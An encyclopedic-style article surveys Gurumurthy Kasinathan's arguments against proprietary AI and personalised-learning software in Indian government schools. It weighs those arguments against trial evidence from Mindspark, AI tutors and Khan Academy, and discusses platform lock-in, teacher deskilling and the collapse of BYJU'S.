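# Gurumurthy Kasinathan on artificial intelligence in schools

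## Kasinathan's work and the schools he writes about

Gurumurthy Kasinathan is the director of IT for Change, a non-profit organisation in Bengaluru, in the south Indian state of Karnataka. He writes about EdTech, the digital devices, software, content and platforms used in education, and since 2019 much of his writing has been about artificial intelligence. He argues that software said to tailor lessons to each child weakens teachers, gives the companies that own the software control of schooling, and exposes children's data. He wants governments to build openly licensed technology that teachers run, as the state of Kerala has done. His examples come mostly from Indian government schools, but he intends the argument to apply to other developing countries too.

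Personalised learning, the main target of his criticism, means software that chooses each pupil's next lesson or exercise from data on that pupil's earlier answers. In *Making AI Work for Indian Education*, Kasinathan (2019) explained how a company builds it. The company first collects many lessons and questions and labels each by subject, grade, language and level. Pupils answer the questions, and an algorithm looks for gaps and misconceptions in their answers and picks material meant to correct them. Their answers to that material guide the next choice. After millions of rounds, the company has a record of which lessons worked for which kind of pupil.

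An AI tutor is a program that works directly with a pupil, explaining material, asking questions and giving feedback. Most are now built on large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, which are trained on vast amounts of text to produce new text. An AI tutor composes its replies as it goes, whereas older adaptive software selects from material that people have written. Kasinathan developed most of his argument with the older software in mind, before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

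### Career and writings

Kasinathan came to education from business. According to his biography on platform.coop, a site about cooperatively owned online platforms, he spent 15 years in companies and five in government. He led projects in several countries for i-flex solutions, a software firm that later became part of Oracle. In government, he worked in the Policy Planning Unit of Karnataka's school education department, which was created through a World Bank programme. IT for Change's staff profile, *Gurumurthy Kasinathan*, lists him as a co-founder and includes his time at the Azim Premji Foundation, a philanthropy active in Indian schooling. He has also taught education leadership and educational technology at the Tata Institute of Social Sciences. He later criticised dealings between software vendors and education departments, having worked for both.

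IT for Change runs projects in government schools, does research, and lobbies against outsourcing. In *Education*, its account of this work, it says it aims to strengthen teacher agency (a teacher's power to decide what to teach, how, and with which tools) and give schools more autonomy. In one joint programme with Karnataka's education department, 20,000 government high school teachers learned to make their own digital lessons. Kasinathan therefore writes as someone whose organisation does the kind of teacher training he recommends. The organisation has also used AI, and its list of his work includes a 2024 project that gave English teachers in government schools AI-driven software to support their teaching. It also campaigns on the wider AI economy, and it ran sessions at a United Nations forum on the information society in Geneva in July 2026. The organisation's campaigns are not evidence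 of Kasinathan's own views on AI in classrooms.

Kasinathan was writing about technology in schools before he wrote about AI. In 2009 he published a policy brief, *ICTs in education. Outsourced versus Integrated Approach*, on the computer programmes that Indian states were then starting in their schools. Karnataka hired vendors to run its programme, while Kerala trained its own staff. In *Technology in School Education*, he summarises the question as whether a state should outsource the main activities or build the competence to do them inside the school system. He firmly favoured the second approach, and he has repeated the comparison in nearly everything he has written since.

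Kasinathan's first AI paper, *Exploring AI in Indian school education*, dates from March 2019. In it, Kasinathan and Yogesh (2019) compared schooling with health care, where AI in India was further along, and warned that algorithms are not neutral. *Making AI Work for Indian Education* followed that summer. It drew on interviews with educationists and organisations building AI software, and remains his fullest treatment of the subject. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, published a revised edition in January 2020.

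Two later texts are about the companies. In *The Edtech Leviathan*, an essay in the *Economic and Political Weekly*, Kasinathan and Dasarathy (2022) examined a partnership that Google announced in June 2021 with BYJU'S, an Indian firm that was then the world's largest EdTech company by valuation. In *The Pandemic and the Platformization of Education*, Kasinathan (2024) argued that the school closures of 2020 and 2021 had sped up platformisation, the process by which a digital intermediary comes to set the terms on which teachers and pupils deal with each other. The most recent text, *Digital Technologies for Equitable Quality Education* (Kasinathan and Sreemala, 2025), is an article in a Brazilian education journal. The argument is Kasinathan's, and Susan Sreemala gave editorial support.

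Little of the work covered here deals with generative AI, which produces text or images on request. In the 2024 chapter, Kasinathan mentions ChatGPT only in passing. He suggests that pupils should interpret and evaluate its output instead of just taking answers from it. He also cites a lawsuit over the data its makers gathered, and lists it with Google Maps and Google Translate as a product built on the unpaid contributions of millions of people. The 2025 article mentions neither ChatGPT nor generative AI. Kasinathan and Sreemala still describe AI in it as machine learning combined with big data to personalise learning, which is a fair description of adaptive software but an incomplete one of a chatbot. The research group on education and technology that he convenes helped organise a May 2025 webinar on generative AI in British universities, but the announcement does not include his own views.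 Searches up to late 2026 found no newspaper article or public statement from 2025 or 2026 in which he discusses AI tutors.

In 2019 Kasinathan named the shortage of data on Indian pupils as one reason why AI had made slower progress in schools than in transport or farming. That obstacle has since shrunk, because a tutor built on a language model is already trained on general text and can be used without such records. But his objection to proprietary software that teachers can neither inspect nor change applies to a chatbot about as well as it did to an adaptive quiz.

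### What he thinks schools are for

Kasinathan starts from the view that education is a public good, by which he means that it must reach everybody and that a market will distribute it unfairly. Its first task, he says, is to develop each person's autonomy and agency and to equip them for life in a community. He takes this view partly from the American philosopher John Dewey, who held that people need education to take part in a democratic society. He also takes it from an official Indian paper on the aims of education, written for the National Curriculum Framework of 2005, in which schooling serves the constitution's promise of a free and equal society. In his December 2021 article on the National Education Policy, he went further and called productive employment a by-product of education, whose main project is justice and equity.

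Test scores are therefore not enough to judge whether software is good for a school. Kasinathan and Dasarathy allow that personalised learning might raise scores, but say it would still leave out most of what a child gets from going to school, such as learning to collaborate, play and disagree with other children. They cite the Brazilian educator Paulo Freire, who thought that pupils treated as containers to be filled grow up docile. On this view, software that delivers the syllabus in small, separate pieces to a child working alone would do harm even if it worked as advertised.

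Few evaluations of EdTech measure autonomy or readiness for citizenship, so a critic who relies on those aims can discount almost any favourable result. But Kasinathan cannot set test scores aside altogether, because his own account of what is wrong with Indian schools depends on them. He cites the Annual Status of Education Report, a household survey of basic skills, which found that a large share of pupils in Class 8 could not read a Class 2 text or do Class 2 arithmetic. A fourteen-year-old who cannot read has little chance of the critical citizenship that Dewey and Freire had in mind. The aims Kasinathan defends are therefore a reason to care about any tool that teaches reading well, as well as to ask what else it does.

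### The schools he has in mind

In his 2019 paper, Kasinathan describes government schools as poor places to learn. Teachers see their job as finishing the syllabus and getting pupils to reproduce the textbook in a written examination, and children memorise without understanding. Classes are large and there are too few teachers. Schools group children by age and teach everyone in a grade the same lesson, although the children may be years apart in what they know. Teachers usually have little information about each child's level. Kasinathan wrote that around 10 per cent of schools had the minimum facilities the law requires and that many lacked electricity.

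The school system is also divided by wealth. Rich families use well-equipped private schools, while many poorer families pay for cheap private ones of doubtful quality. Government schools serve many of the rest, and their teachers often come from a different caste and class from their pupils. Access to technology is unequal in the same way. In a 2021 article, Kasinathan cited an estimate that more than 80 per cent of government school pupils had been unable to use digital education regularly during the pandemic. The estimate covers only the period when schools were closed. It came from the National Coalition on the Education Emergency, a school-reopening campaign that he had helped to found.

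Companies selling personalised learning could use much of this description in a sales pitch. A program that finds each child's level seems an obvious help to a teacher with fifty children at five different levels, and Kasinathan agrees. He wrote in 2019 that the biggest contribution AI should make in India is to help teachers move away from a single lesson for all, by suggesting varied material and methods for them to choose from. He differs from the EdTech companies in wanting the teacher to make that choice.

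His remarks about teachers are harder to reconcile. In 2019 Kasinathan described a "poorly qualified and demotivated teacher force". In 2025 Kasinathan and Sreemala objected to the popular belief that teachers lack motivation and ability and are the main problem in schools. The two statements are consistent only if the system causes the weakness, which seems to be his view, since the 2019 passage goes on to mention isolation and a lack of trust. In that case, training teachers and giving them more authority would address the weakness, while software would only work around it. But training takes years, and a child in Class 5 today will have left school before it has much effect. Those who favour giving software directly to pupils can reasonably press him on this.

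### Government policy from 2018 to 2026

*Making AI Work for Indian Education* is largely a reply to *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, a discussion paper that NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, published in June 2018. The discussion paper named education as one of five sectors where AI could do most for society. It proposed using AI to personalise learning, automate administrative work, and predict which pupils might drop out, so that schools could step in or recommend vocational training. It also observed that schools had been slow to adopt new technology and that people often attributed this to unwilling teachers and students.

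Kasinathan rejected the diagnosis, arguing that teachers' unwillingness explained very little. Under the central government's earlier school computer programme, most states had contracted private companies to build, own and operate the computer rooms before transferring them to the schools. The companies also taught the classes, and teachers, he said, had no part in the design. Connecting computers with the teaching of mathematics or history is slow and expensive, and the companies had little commercial reason to do it, so the machines stayed separate from ordinary lessons and often stood idle.

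He was more alarmed by the idea of using predictions to steer pupils towards vocational training. Data from India's past will show that children of marginalised castes tended to leave school early for badly paid work. If officials act on predictions from an algorithm trained on that data, they will send the next generation the same way, and Kasinathan and Dasarathy add that the result will carry the authority of science. The mechanism is plausible, but his evidence for it comes from policing and credit scoring in the United States and from the algorithm that graded British school-leavers in 2020. He mentions that Google and Microsoft were already analysing drop-out data in the state of Andhra Pradesh but reports no results from either project. Whether a prediction that a girl is likely to leave school harms her also depends on how the school uses it, since the school could send a teacher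 to visit her at home, a use NITI Aayog had also proposed.

Kasinathan responded more warmly to the National Education Policy 2020, the central government's framework for schools and universities. In a 2021 article he welcomed its treatment of technology as a means to educational ends, its plans for teaching material in many Indian languages, and its call for heavy public investment in digital infrastructure. He faulted the government for stopping short of requiring open licences, and for treating teacher training as practice in using online tools when teachers also need to judge whether to use them. By 2024 he was more critical, calling the policy's proposal that AI analyse pupils' answers and draw up a learning path for each child naive because the government had not required that the algorithms be open and audited.

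The government has since moved on to teaching children about AI. On 1 April 2026 the Ministry of Education, in *Union Education Minister launches CBSE's new curriculum on Computational Thinking* (2026), announced a course in computational thinking and AI for Classes 3 to 8, starting in the 2026–27 school year. Computational thinking here means logical reasoning, spotting patterns and breaking a large problem into smaller ones. Children practise it through mathematical games, puzzles, worksheets and group tasks, and lessons on AI itself build on it in the higher classes. The course is part of the curriculum of the Central Board of Secondary Education (CBSE), a national examination board. Most state government schools, including those in Karnataka where IT for Change works, follow state boards with their own syllabuses.

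Kasinathan takes different views of teaching about AI and teaching by AI. He has favoured teaching about AI since 2019, when he called for it in secondary and higher education so that citizens could argue about AI's effects on work, inequality and schooling. He wanted it in university courses in sociology, economics and political science as well as in science. He was wary of it for younger children. The 2020 policy provides for coding in the middle years of school, and in the 2021 article he urged caution, citing the hype companies used to sell coding classes to parents and the risk of addiction to devices.

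The course begins in Class 3, when children are about eight, which is well before the stage he recommended. He does not appear to have commented on it. His stated reasons for caution apply only weakly to puzzles and worksheets, which need no screen or paid subscription. The ministry's aims include ethical decision-making and responsible use, which overlap with part of what he asked for, but its announcement omits the political question he put first, which is when a society should decline to use a technology. The announcement also does not provide for software that teaches the children. Most of his objections concern that kind of software, which the 2020 policy proposes in the form of an AI-drawn learning path.

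## Can software personalise learning?

Kasinathan's main reason for wanting AI in schools at all is that pupils in a single class are at widely different levels. In *Adapting for scale*, Muralidharan and Singh (2025) measured this spread in government schools in Rajasthan, a large north-western state. The average Class 8 pupil there did mathematics at a Class 4 level. Some pupils were at Class 2 level and a few at Class 8, and about four-fifths of the variation in Class 8 was within single classrooms. A teacher who follows the Class 8 textbook is therefore teaching at the right level for only a small part of the class.

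In his 2019 paper, Kasinathan suggested that software could assess each page of a pupil's work as she finished it, as well as choose lessons and exercises, so that the teacher could adjust help for that pupil straight away.

### How the software picks an exercise

Kasinathan's main example is Mindspark, a program made by the Indian company Educational Initiatives. More than two million pupils had used it by 2019. Kasinathan and Yogesh explain it using addition. A pupil who can add two-digit numbers without carrying moves on to sums that need carrying. A pupil who gets them wrong receives more two-digit sums, or single-digit ones, or a word problem closer to her own life.

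In an invented example, the company's staff have tagged the question 27 + 15 as addition with carrying and given it a class level. A pupil who types 32 instead of 42 has added 7 and 5, written down the 2 and forgotten to carry the ten. A pupil who types 312 has written the two column totals, 3 and 12, side by side, and probably does not understand place value. A pupil who types 43 may only have miscounted. The program compares each answer with error patterns like these and chooses the next exercise to match, perhaps another carrying sum for the pupil who typed 32 and a picture of sticks in bundles of ten for the pupil who typed 312. It then uses their next answers to confirm or correct the diagnosis and revise its estimate of what each pupil can do.

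Mindspark sets each pupil's starting point with a diagnostic test, which pupils repeat every school year. The program receives only what the pupil enters, so it cannot distinguish a lucky guess from understanding. An AI tutor can also ask the pupil how she got her answer and respond to her explanation, if she gives one.

### Working alone, in small pieces

Kasinathan objects that AI in education has focused on the individual learner. He draws on social constructivism, the theory that people build knowledge by interacting with others, which implies that a child needs classmates and a teacher to learn more than she could alone. The objection applies most strongly to companies that offer software in place of school. In his 2024 article on the pandemic, Kasinathan quotes a BYJU'S sales pitch that told a parent, "You don't even need school or teachers".

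The objection is weaker against software that takes up a few lessons a week. In the Rajasthan schools, Mindspark filled six of the 48 weekly periods. Where there were too few computers, two pupils shared one, and the programme encouraged them to discuss each answer before entering it. The lessons Mindspark replaced were not obviously more sociable, since Kasinathan himself describes ordinary teaching in government schools as memorising the textbook for the examination.

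Kasinathan also worries about what the software leaves out, and he borrows the word "learnification" from the media scholars José van Dijck and Thomas Poell to describe the problem. For them, education develops a person's intellectual, social and technical skills together over many years. Companies that sell personalised learning concentrate on short-term learning, which they can divide into measurable units such as a brief lesson and a quiz. Learnification happens when a school accepts these units as a substitute for education. Kasinathan fears that critical thinking and open-ended exploration will disappear as a result.

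How much this matters depends on the subject. Carrying in addition divides into small steps, and a child who has not mastered them needs practice, but the causes of a famine do not divide so neatly. The practical danger is that a school will give more of its week to whatever the software teaches, and there was some sign of this in Rajasthan. In Classes 6 to 8, the schools with Mindspark gave about a quarter more time to mathematics and Hindi and 5 to 10 per cent less to other subjects. Examination marks in those other subjects were slightly lower, though the differences could be due to chance.

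Kasinathan also compares AI-driven learning to the work of B. F. Skinner, the American psychologist who explained behaviour by its consequences. In what Skinner called operant conditioning, a trainer rewards each small step towards the behaviour he wants. Skinner built teaching machines on this principle. They asked pupils short questions and told them at once whether they were right. Kasinathan thinks that Skinner misunderstood cognition. He also objects on moral grounds, quoting the novelist Anthony Burgess, who considered the enforced conditioning of a mind evil however good the social purpose.

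The small steps and instant feedback are similar, but a program that treats 32 differently from 312 is designed to infer what the pupil believes, and Skinner's theory made no use of hidden beliefs. Burgess's remark is about force. If correcting sums on the spot counted as conditioning in his sense, a teacher who corrected them in class would be conditioning pupils too. The comparison better fits apps that choose material to keep a child using them. Kasinathan says that most EdTech apps treat what a pupil is drawn to as a guide to what she needs, and serve her content that hooks her. Skinner would have recognised that method, which can keep a child using an app even when she is learning nothing.

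### Predicting a child's future

Kasinathan's objection about inequality concerns software that predicts pupils' futures. In an invented example, Kavita and Rohan are in Class 8 and both score 62 out of 100. Their state's education department has a program that estimates each pupil's chance of finishing Class 12 and recommends vocational training to anyone whose chance is below 60 per cent. In past records, among pupils with similar marks, 80 of every 100 from Rohan's community finished school, compared with 45 of every 100 from Kavita's, where families more often needed a child's wages. The program therefore gives Rohan an 80 per cent chance and Kavita 45 per cent, and her school moves her to a tailoring course that ends before Class 12.

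The estimate may be quite accurate as an average, but 45 of every 100 pupils like Kavita would have finished school, and the rule removes them too. When the department later retrains the program on new records, the completion rate for pupils like her will have fallen from 45 per cent to zero, which makes the recommendation look better founded. Deleting the pupils' community from the data might not help, because a child's village or her father's occupation can reveal it. The department could instead have treated the same estimate as a reason to offer Kavita a scholarship.

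Kasinathan would object to the tailoring course even if the program never made a mistake. He and Yogesh point out that people already make such predictions under the caste system, for example that a potter's son has his best chance as a potter. They argue that education should strengthen a child's power to choose, so choosing her path by her measured aptitude may be wrong however accurate the measurement. People who think schools should above all prepare children for work they are likely to get will disagree, and better software will not settle that disagreement. Kasinathan repeated the warning about inequality in a September 2021 webinar held by the National Council of Educational Research and Training, a government body. According to IT for Change's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Education*, he said that big data could worsen social and economic divisions in education.

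A program that only picks the next sum does not predict a child's career. In Rajasthan, Muralidharan and Singh found that boys and girls gained about equally from Mindspark, as did richer and poorer pupils. A program like this could still entrench inequality by keeping weak pupils on easy material for years. On Mindspark's own diagnostic tests, however, the Rajasthan pupils moved up about 1.7 class levels in mathematics and 2.1 in Hindi over 18 months. That measure had no comparison group, but the gains suggest that the pupils were not stuck on easy material.

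### Mindspark in Delhi and Rajasthan

In a randomised trial in Delhi, published in 2019, Muralidharan, Singh and Ganimian offered 314 pupils places at after-school centres that used Mindspark. After four and a half months, these pupils were 0.37 standard deviations ahead of those not offered a place in mathematics and 0.23 ahead in Hindi. The mathematics gain would lift a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 64th percentile. Kasinathan and Yogesh cite an early version of this study, but only for the quantity of data held by the company behind Mindspark. They do not mention the result, which was the best evidence then available against their doubts.

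But the Delhi pupils had volunteered, and the centres had their own staff and taught outside school hours. Muralidharan and Singh ran a much larger trial in 80 government schools in Rajasthan to find out whether Mindspark would work in ordinary lessons. They paired schools of similar size and drew lots to decide which school in each pair would get a computer lab. About 6,500 pupils in Classes 1 to 8 used the program in 40 schools, and the other 40 carried on as usual. The researchers tested both groups with questions that did not come from Mindspark.

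After 18 months, pupils in the Mindspark schools were 0.22 standard deviations ahead in mathematics and 0.20 ahead in Hindi. Pupils in the other schools had improved by 0.47 and 0.31 over the same period, so Mindspark increased progress by about half in mathematics and two-thirds in Hindi. Extra lesson time does not seem to explain this, because the gains from Mindspark were nearly the same as overall in classes where both schools in a pair spent equal time on the subject. Weaker pupils improved more on easy questions, and in mathematics stronger pupils improved more on hard ones, as one would expect if the program was matching exercises to pupils.

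These results weaken Kasinathan's claim that software cannot adapt well to a child, at least for basic mathematics and reading. They also go against his prediction that personalised software will push schools further towards rote learning, because the program helped pupils understand concepts more than it prepared them for examinations. Marks in the schools' own examinations did not rise, which might disappoint parents whose children need to pass. In the second year, more than 97 per cent of the mathematics questions that Mindspark gave to Class 8 pupils were below Class 8 level, to match what the pupils could do, while the examination covered Class 8 work. Nearly all the teachers found the program useful, mainly for helping pupils understand concepts and hardly at all for examinations.

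The 80 schools were larger and better equipped than most, and Educational Initiatives had selected them because they had room for a lab, so the trial provides little evidence about schools without electricity. Earlier attempts to replace some teaching with computers had often failed. Muralidharan and Singh cite programmes in Brazil and Colombia that had no clear effect and one in India that lowered scores. Officials have nevertheless widely adopted the Rajasthan model. By 2024–25, Mindspark was running in more than 2,200 government schools in thirteen states, with over 266,000 pupils, according to J-PAL's *Scaling Personalized Adaptive Learning (PAL) for Math and Language in India*.

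### Trials of AI tutors

Mindspark chooses from exercises that people wrote. Evidence on software tutors that compose their own replies is newer and more mixed. The most favourable large trial was in Sierra Leone, where Google and its partner Fab AI tested Guided Learning, a feature of Google's Gemini model that coaches pupils through a problem. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial of 1,763 junior secondary pupils in 48 mathematics classrooms, in which teachers used Gemini in half of each week's lessons for eight weeks. Half of the classrooms served as controls, according to the AEA RCT Registry, a public register of experiments. Pupils whose classes had Gemini finished 0.26 standard deviations ahead of those in the control classes.

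With so few classrooms, the estimate is rough. The published significance level implies that the true effect could plausibly lie anywhere between about 0.03 and 0.49. In *Empowering African students and teachers with AI*, Google equates the gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries. This conversion makes the gain look large because pupils in those countries usually learn little in a year. At the pace of the Rajasthan pupils who did not have Mindspark, a gain of 0.26 would take about ten months. The comparison is loose because the tests differ, but that much progress in eight weeks would still be remarkable.

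Ghahramani (2026) also reported, in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, that stronger pupils gained most. This gives Kasinathan better evidence on inequality than his American examples from policing and credit scoring, although the cause is different, since nobody sorted these pupils or predicted their futures. A pupil who reads well and knows what to ask probably gets more from a conversation with a machine, so an AI tutor can widen a gap while helping everyone.

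*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed 18 middle schools in Tennessee, in the United States, for two years. Pupils chosen at random spent their daily remedial mathematics session on Khan Academy, a non-profit's website of lessons and exercises, with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, available. They gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about as much as other studies had found for Khan Academy without AI. One explanation in the paper is that pupils seldom opened the tutor and rarely discussed mathematics with it when they did. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat, an education news site, that Khanmigo was ready for a keen pupil but that most pupils did not use it as a tutor.

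In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Sal Khan, who founded Khan Academy, emphasises a different figure from the same trial, an estimated gain of 0.14 from a full year of active participation. That figure is useful to a school that can get its pupils to take part. It does not show that the AI helped, since active participants also did more of the ordinary exercises.

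Younger children have been no keener. *Access is Not Enough* (2026) reports two American trials of an AI reading tutor in elementary schools. The schools set aside time for pupils to use it, but nearly half of those working independently never did, and the rest averaged two to five minutes a week. When an adult sat with the pupils to keep them engaged, without teaching them, use rose by one to four minutes a week.

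### Software and the caring teacher

In the 2024 article, Kasinathan argues that no AI can match a capable and caring teacher. He reasons that algorithms have no intelligence and only process "our digitized past" to make predictions, so their responses to a child will probably be inferior. He cites the computer scientist Kentaro Toyama, who wrote in 2011 that no technology in the foreseeable future could give pupils the attention, encouragement or occasional scolding that dedicated adults give.

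This no longer holds as a claim about intellectual ability. Language models now solve mathematics far beyond any school syllabus, and AI systems have proved theorems that nobody had proved before, so a program that learns from past data can do more than repeat it. An AI tutor can explain carrying in five different ways and will not lose patience when a pupil asks again. Even Mindspark, which is much simpler, adapted to pupils better than the lessons it replaced. Kasinathan also sets a demanding standard of comparison. Muralidharan and Singh point out that even a qualified and motivated teacher would struggle with a class whose pupils range from Class 2 to Class 8 level, and many pupils in government schools do not have a teacher like that.

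His argument is much stronger as a claim about motivation. The American pupils had a patient and knowledgeable tutor on the screen and mostly ignored it. In Rajasthan, each lab had an assistant, paid about 10,000 rupees a month, who looked after the computers and helped pupils log in. In the third year, to save money, the programme made each assistant cover three or four schools. Use of Mindspark fell by about half. It recovered after the organisers saw the figures and spoke to the schools, but over the whole year it was about 15 per cent lower. Pupils still appeared to learn as much from each hour on Mindspark as before, but they spent fewer hours on it.

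Those assistants had no training in teaching, and the regular teachers, who were supposed to come to the lab, were there only about half the time. So the software needed an adult in the room, but that adult did not have to be the gifted teacher Kasinathan has in mind. Other evidence gives teachers a larger role. Muralidharan and Singh cite a programme of video lessons in Pakistan that raised scores when it trained and involved teachers and lowered them when it did not. Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal studied 83 residential government schools in Uttar Pradesh that all had access to Khan Academy. In *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*, they credit the large gains to supervised support in school. They argue that such programmes often disappoint because schools struggle to organise their use, even when the technology works.

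People can also take part in an AI tutor's conversations with pupils. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a report by Google and the mathematics platform Eedi, describes a small trial with 165 pupils in five British secondary schools. Expert tutors supervised the AI and could revise its messages, so the claim in the report's title applies to AI tutoring under expert supervision. Few government schools in India could provide an expert for every chat.

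Knowing a child involves more than getting her to work. A teacher may notice that a girl has stopped talking to her friends, or know that her father has lost his job, neither of which appears in Mindspark's records of her answers. Test scores do not measure the value of this attention, or whether a pupil taught partly by software grows up more ready to argue with other people and think for herself. Pupils and teachers in Rajasthan told interviewers that they found Mindspark very useful, which is encouraging but is not evidence on either point. Muralidharan and Singh had planned to follow the pupils for longer, but soon after the third year the pandemic closed the schools for about 18 months. They gave up the plan because the results would have been too hard to interpret.

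## Who controls teaching and pupils' data

In his 2019 paper, Kasinathan contrasts tools with platforms. A teacher using a tool such as a blackboard decides what goes on it, and the firm that made it has no further say. On a platform, teachers and pupils interact under rules that the company running it writes and can change. Mindspark is a platform in this sense, because Educational Initiatives decides how the program picks a pupil's next exercise. The distinction is less sharp than he makes it, because one of his own examples of lost control is Windows XP, which ran on the user's own computer and which most people would call a tool. When Microsoft stopped supporting it, institutions whose machines could not run a newer version had to buy new ones.

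### From a free app to a public contract

In his 2024 article on the pandemic, Kasinathan explains how a company can go from giving away an app to running much of a school system. The company charges nothing at first and earns money from advertising or a paid version with more features. As more people join, the platform becomes more useful to each of them, which economists call a network effect. For example, a teacher can easily share a worksheet with colleagues who use the same app, which gives other colleagues a reason to join. Start-ups therefore try almost anything to gain users, hoping to own the one platform everybody needs. People then stay out of habit, since a new program takes effort to learn, and he expects those who start as children to find leaving hardest.

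The result is vendor lock-in, dependence on one supplier because leaving would cost too much. Suppose a state pays a company 20 million rupees a year for software, and an equally good rival charges the same. Switching would cost 50 million rupees for retraining teachers and rebuilding lessons saved in the company's format. Over a five-year contract, the company can charge up to 10 million rupees a year more than its rival before switching saves the state money. The state can reduce that margin by requiring the company, before signing, to agree to hand over lessons and records in a format other programs can read.

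Kasinathan argues that once most teachers and pupils use a platform, governments feel pressure to hire the company that runs it to supply content, teaching methods and assessment, which are the core of a school's work. A school system that buys these will gradually lose the staff who could have produced them, and will then depend on the company whatever it charges.

Each step is familiar from office software and social media, but the evidence from schools is thin. Kasinathan cites contracts that American school systems signed with Apple, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. These show that governments buy such services, but not that they cannot stop. No company is close to running India's schools, either. India has about 1.5 million of them, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *How AI helps to bridge learning gaps in Indian schools*, and the government programme that uses Mindspark reaches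 around 2,200. The network effect also depends on what the software does. A child practising sums gains little when another child starts using the same software, except that the company has more answers to learn from. The effect is much stronger for shared documents and messages, so Google is more likely to become a monopoly than a firm that sells lessons.

### Teachers as Uber drivers

Kasinathan compares the teacher on a mature platform to an Uber driver. The driver can accept or refuse a trip, but Uber decides the fare, the passenger and the route. Driver and passenger deal with each other only through the app, and Uber keeps detailed records on both. He thinks this arrangement would be worse in teaching than in taxis, because children learn a great deal through their relationship with a teacher.

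Kasinathan thinks both recorded and live online lessons can do harm. When pupils learn from recorded lessons, the company needs teachers mainly to supply the content, and needs few of them once it has enough. Teachers in ordinary schools are then at risk too if they mostly pass on what is in the textbook, since a platform can do that easily. Live online lessons still need a teacher, but a company that signs up thousands of teachers can dictate terms to each one. They become gig workers, and he expects them to spend their time coaching pupils for exams.

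Both are forecasts, and he gives no figures for teachers who have lost posts or pay. The comparison fits private online tutoring best. A government school teacher is paid by the state and sees the same children every day, and no company can reassign those children to someone else overnight. Software would displace her only if the government decided to leave teaching posts empty and use screens instead.

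That is plausible in a system already short of teachers. Mindspark raised scores in Rajasthan while untrained assistants looked after the computer labs and the regular teachers were often absent. A finance department could cite this result to justify replacing teachers with assistants. The trial did not test that, however, because ordinary lessons still filled most of the week.

The argument about recorded lessons raises another problem for Kasinathan. If a video can do as well as the rote teaching he describes in government schools, the case for keeping teachers depends on what they could do with better training and more freedom. Few pupils in those schools have yet seen teaching of that kind.

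### Deskilling

Kasinathan argues that teachers who keep their jobs can still lose their skills, because when an app chooses and explains material, they stop exercising the judgement those tasks require. Officials can cause the same loss by prescribing lessons. Indian education departments have long used the textbook to control what teachers do. With digital devices, they can send every school the same "teacher-proof" lesson, which leaves the teacher nothing to decide, and check through cameras and app records that she taught it. During the pandemic, some teachers received digital lessons with a strict warning not to add to or change them. Kasinathan also points to shops and warehouses where software already directs each step of a worker's day.

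Kasinathan recognises that public school systems are hierarchical and readily use technology to tighten control from above, even when no company is involved. Replacing a company's software with the government's own would not help a teacher whose education department tells her to play a video and say nothing.

International bodies now share much of his concern. The Teacher Task Force, an alliance of governments, agencies, companies and civil society groups, warns in its 2025 position paper, *Promoting and protecting teacher agency in the age of artificial intelligence*, that teachers may lose essential skills if they hand lesson planning and feedback to AI, and that standardised AI procedures may override their judgement. Its short guide to the paper adds that underfunded "teacherless" models could widen inequality. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, also raises the loss of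 skills as a concern in its *Digital Education Outlook 2026*. Mutlu Cukurova wrote both the position paper and the OECD's chapter on how teachers and AI can work together, so the two documents are not fully independent.

The Teacher Task Force and the OECD are both less hostile to AI than Kasinathan is to proprietary platforms. The Teacher Task Force wants AI to support teachers, though it calls the evidence for AI's benefits weak. The OECD is more confident, and argues that tools designed with teachers can improve teaching while leaving teachers in charge.

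So far researchers have measured the benefits better than the loss of skill. The OECD reports that secondary science teachers in England spent 31 per cent less time planning when they used generative AI. In another study, pass rates rose by nine percentage points among students whose inexperienced tutors had AI support, and by less when the tutors were more experienced. These results are little help in judging whether a teacher who has planned with AI for five years can still plan without it. The nearest evidence comes from a field experiment with pupils in Türkiye, who did much better work while they had GPT-4 but did 17 per cent worse once the researchers took it away. Something similar could happen to teachers, particularly new ones who have never planned a term's lessons themselves.

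Teachers who decide for themselves how to use AI seem to hand over less of their work than Kasinathan fears. Farooq, Khan and Raza (2026), in *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI*, interviewed 13 teachers in the Pakistani province of Punjab, most of whom worked in government or private schools. Nine accepted AI drafts or substantial help with lesson plans, but none let AI draft the learning objectives, and eleven did not delegate the task of encouraging pupils. They were most willing to delegate when they could check the result against a textbook or marking scheme. Several government-school teachers refused to let AI mark quizzes even with an answer key, because pupils expected to see the teacher's own effort.

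The sample is small and the researchers did not watch anyone teach. But no one prescribed the software to these teachers, so their answers fit Kasinathan's view that control matters more than the technology. Farooq and colleagues also found that checking AI output takes time and subject knowledge, and that government schools gave teachers less support for it than private ones did. Even without being ordered to, a teacher with fifty pupils and no free period may accept whatever the chatbot produces.

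### BYJU'S

BYJU'S is the company Kasinathan discusses most, and it has since become a test of his predictions. He accuses its salespeople of exploiting poor parents who could not judge what they were buying and signing them up for long-term products. Digital lessons are easy to package at many prices, so a company can offer each family something it can "just barely" afford and play on parents' fear that other children will get ahead.

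He also cites an agreement for the state of Andhra Pradesh to distribute BYJU'S content in government schools. Kasinathan dates it to 2023, but Indian newspapers reported the signing in June 2022. They also reported that BYJU'S would supply the content free while the state paid for tablets. This arrangement matches the start of the sequence he describes and shows how accepting free content can commit a government to related spending.

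The company then collapsed, and its parent, Think and Learn, entered insolvency proceedings in 2024. In late 2026 the courts were still dealing with its remaining assets. In August 2026 a tribunal froze goods that the insolvency administrator had auctioned. Business Standard's *NCLT stays ₹16-cr sale of Byju's K3-linked assets, flags valuation concerns* (2026) reported allegations that the goods were worth 1.5 billion rupees but sold for 160 million. The administrator's side said that the goods belonged to Think and Learn and that its creditors had approved the sale, according to The Pioneer's *Tribunal Halts Byju’s asset sale as allegations mount against resolution professional* (2026). In September the tribunal approved a settlement with lenders and the Manipal Group in a separate dispute over Aakash, a chain of coaching centres, according to Business Today's *Aakash dispute settled* (2026).

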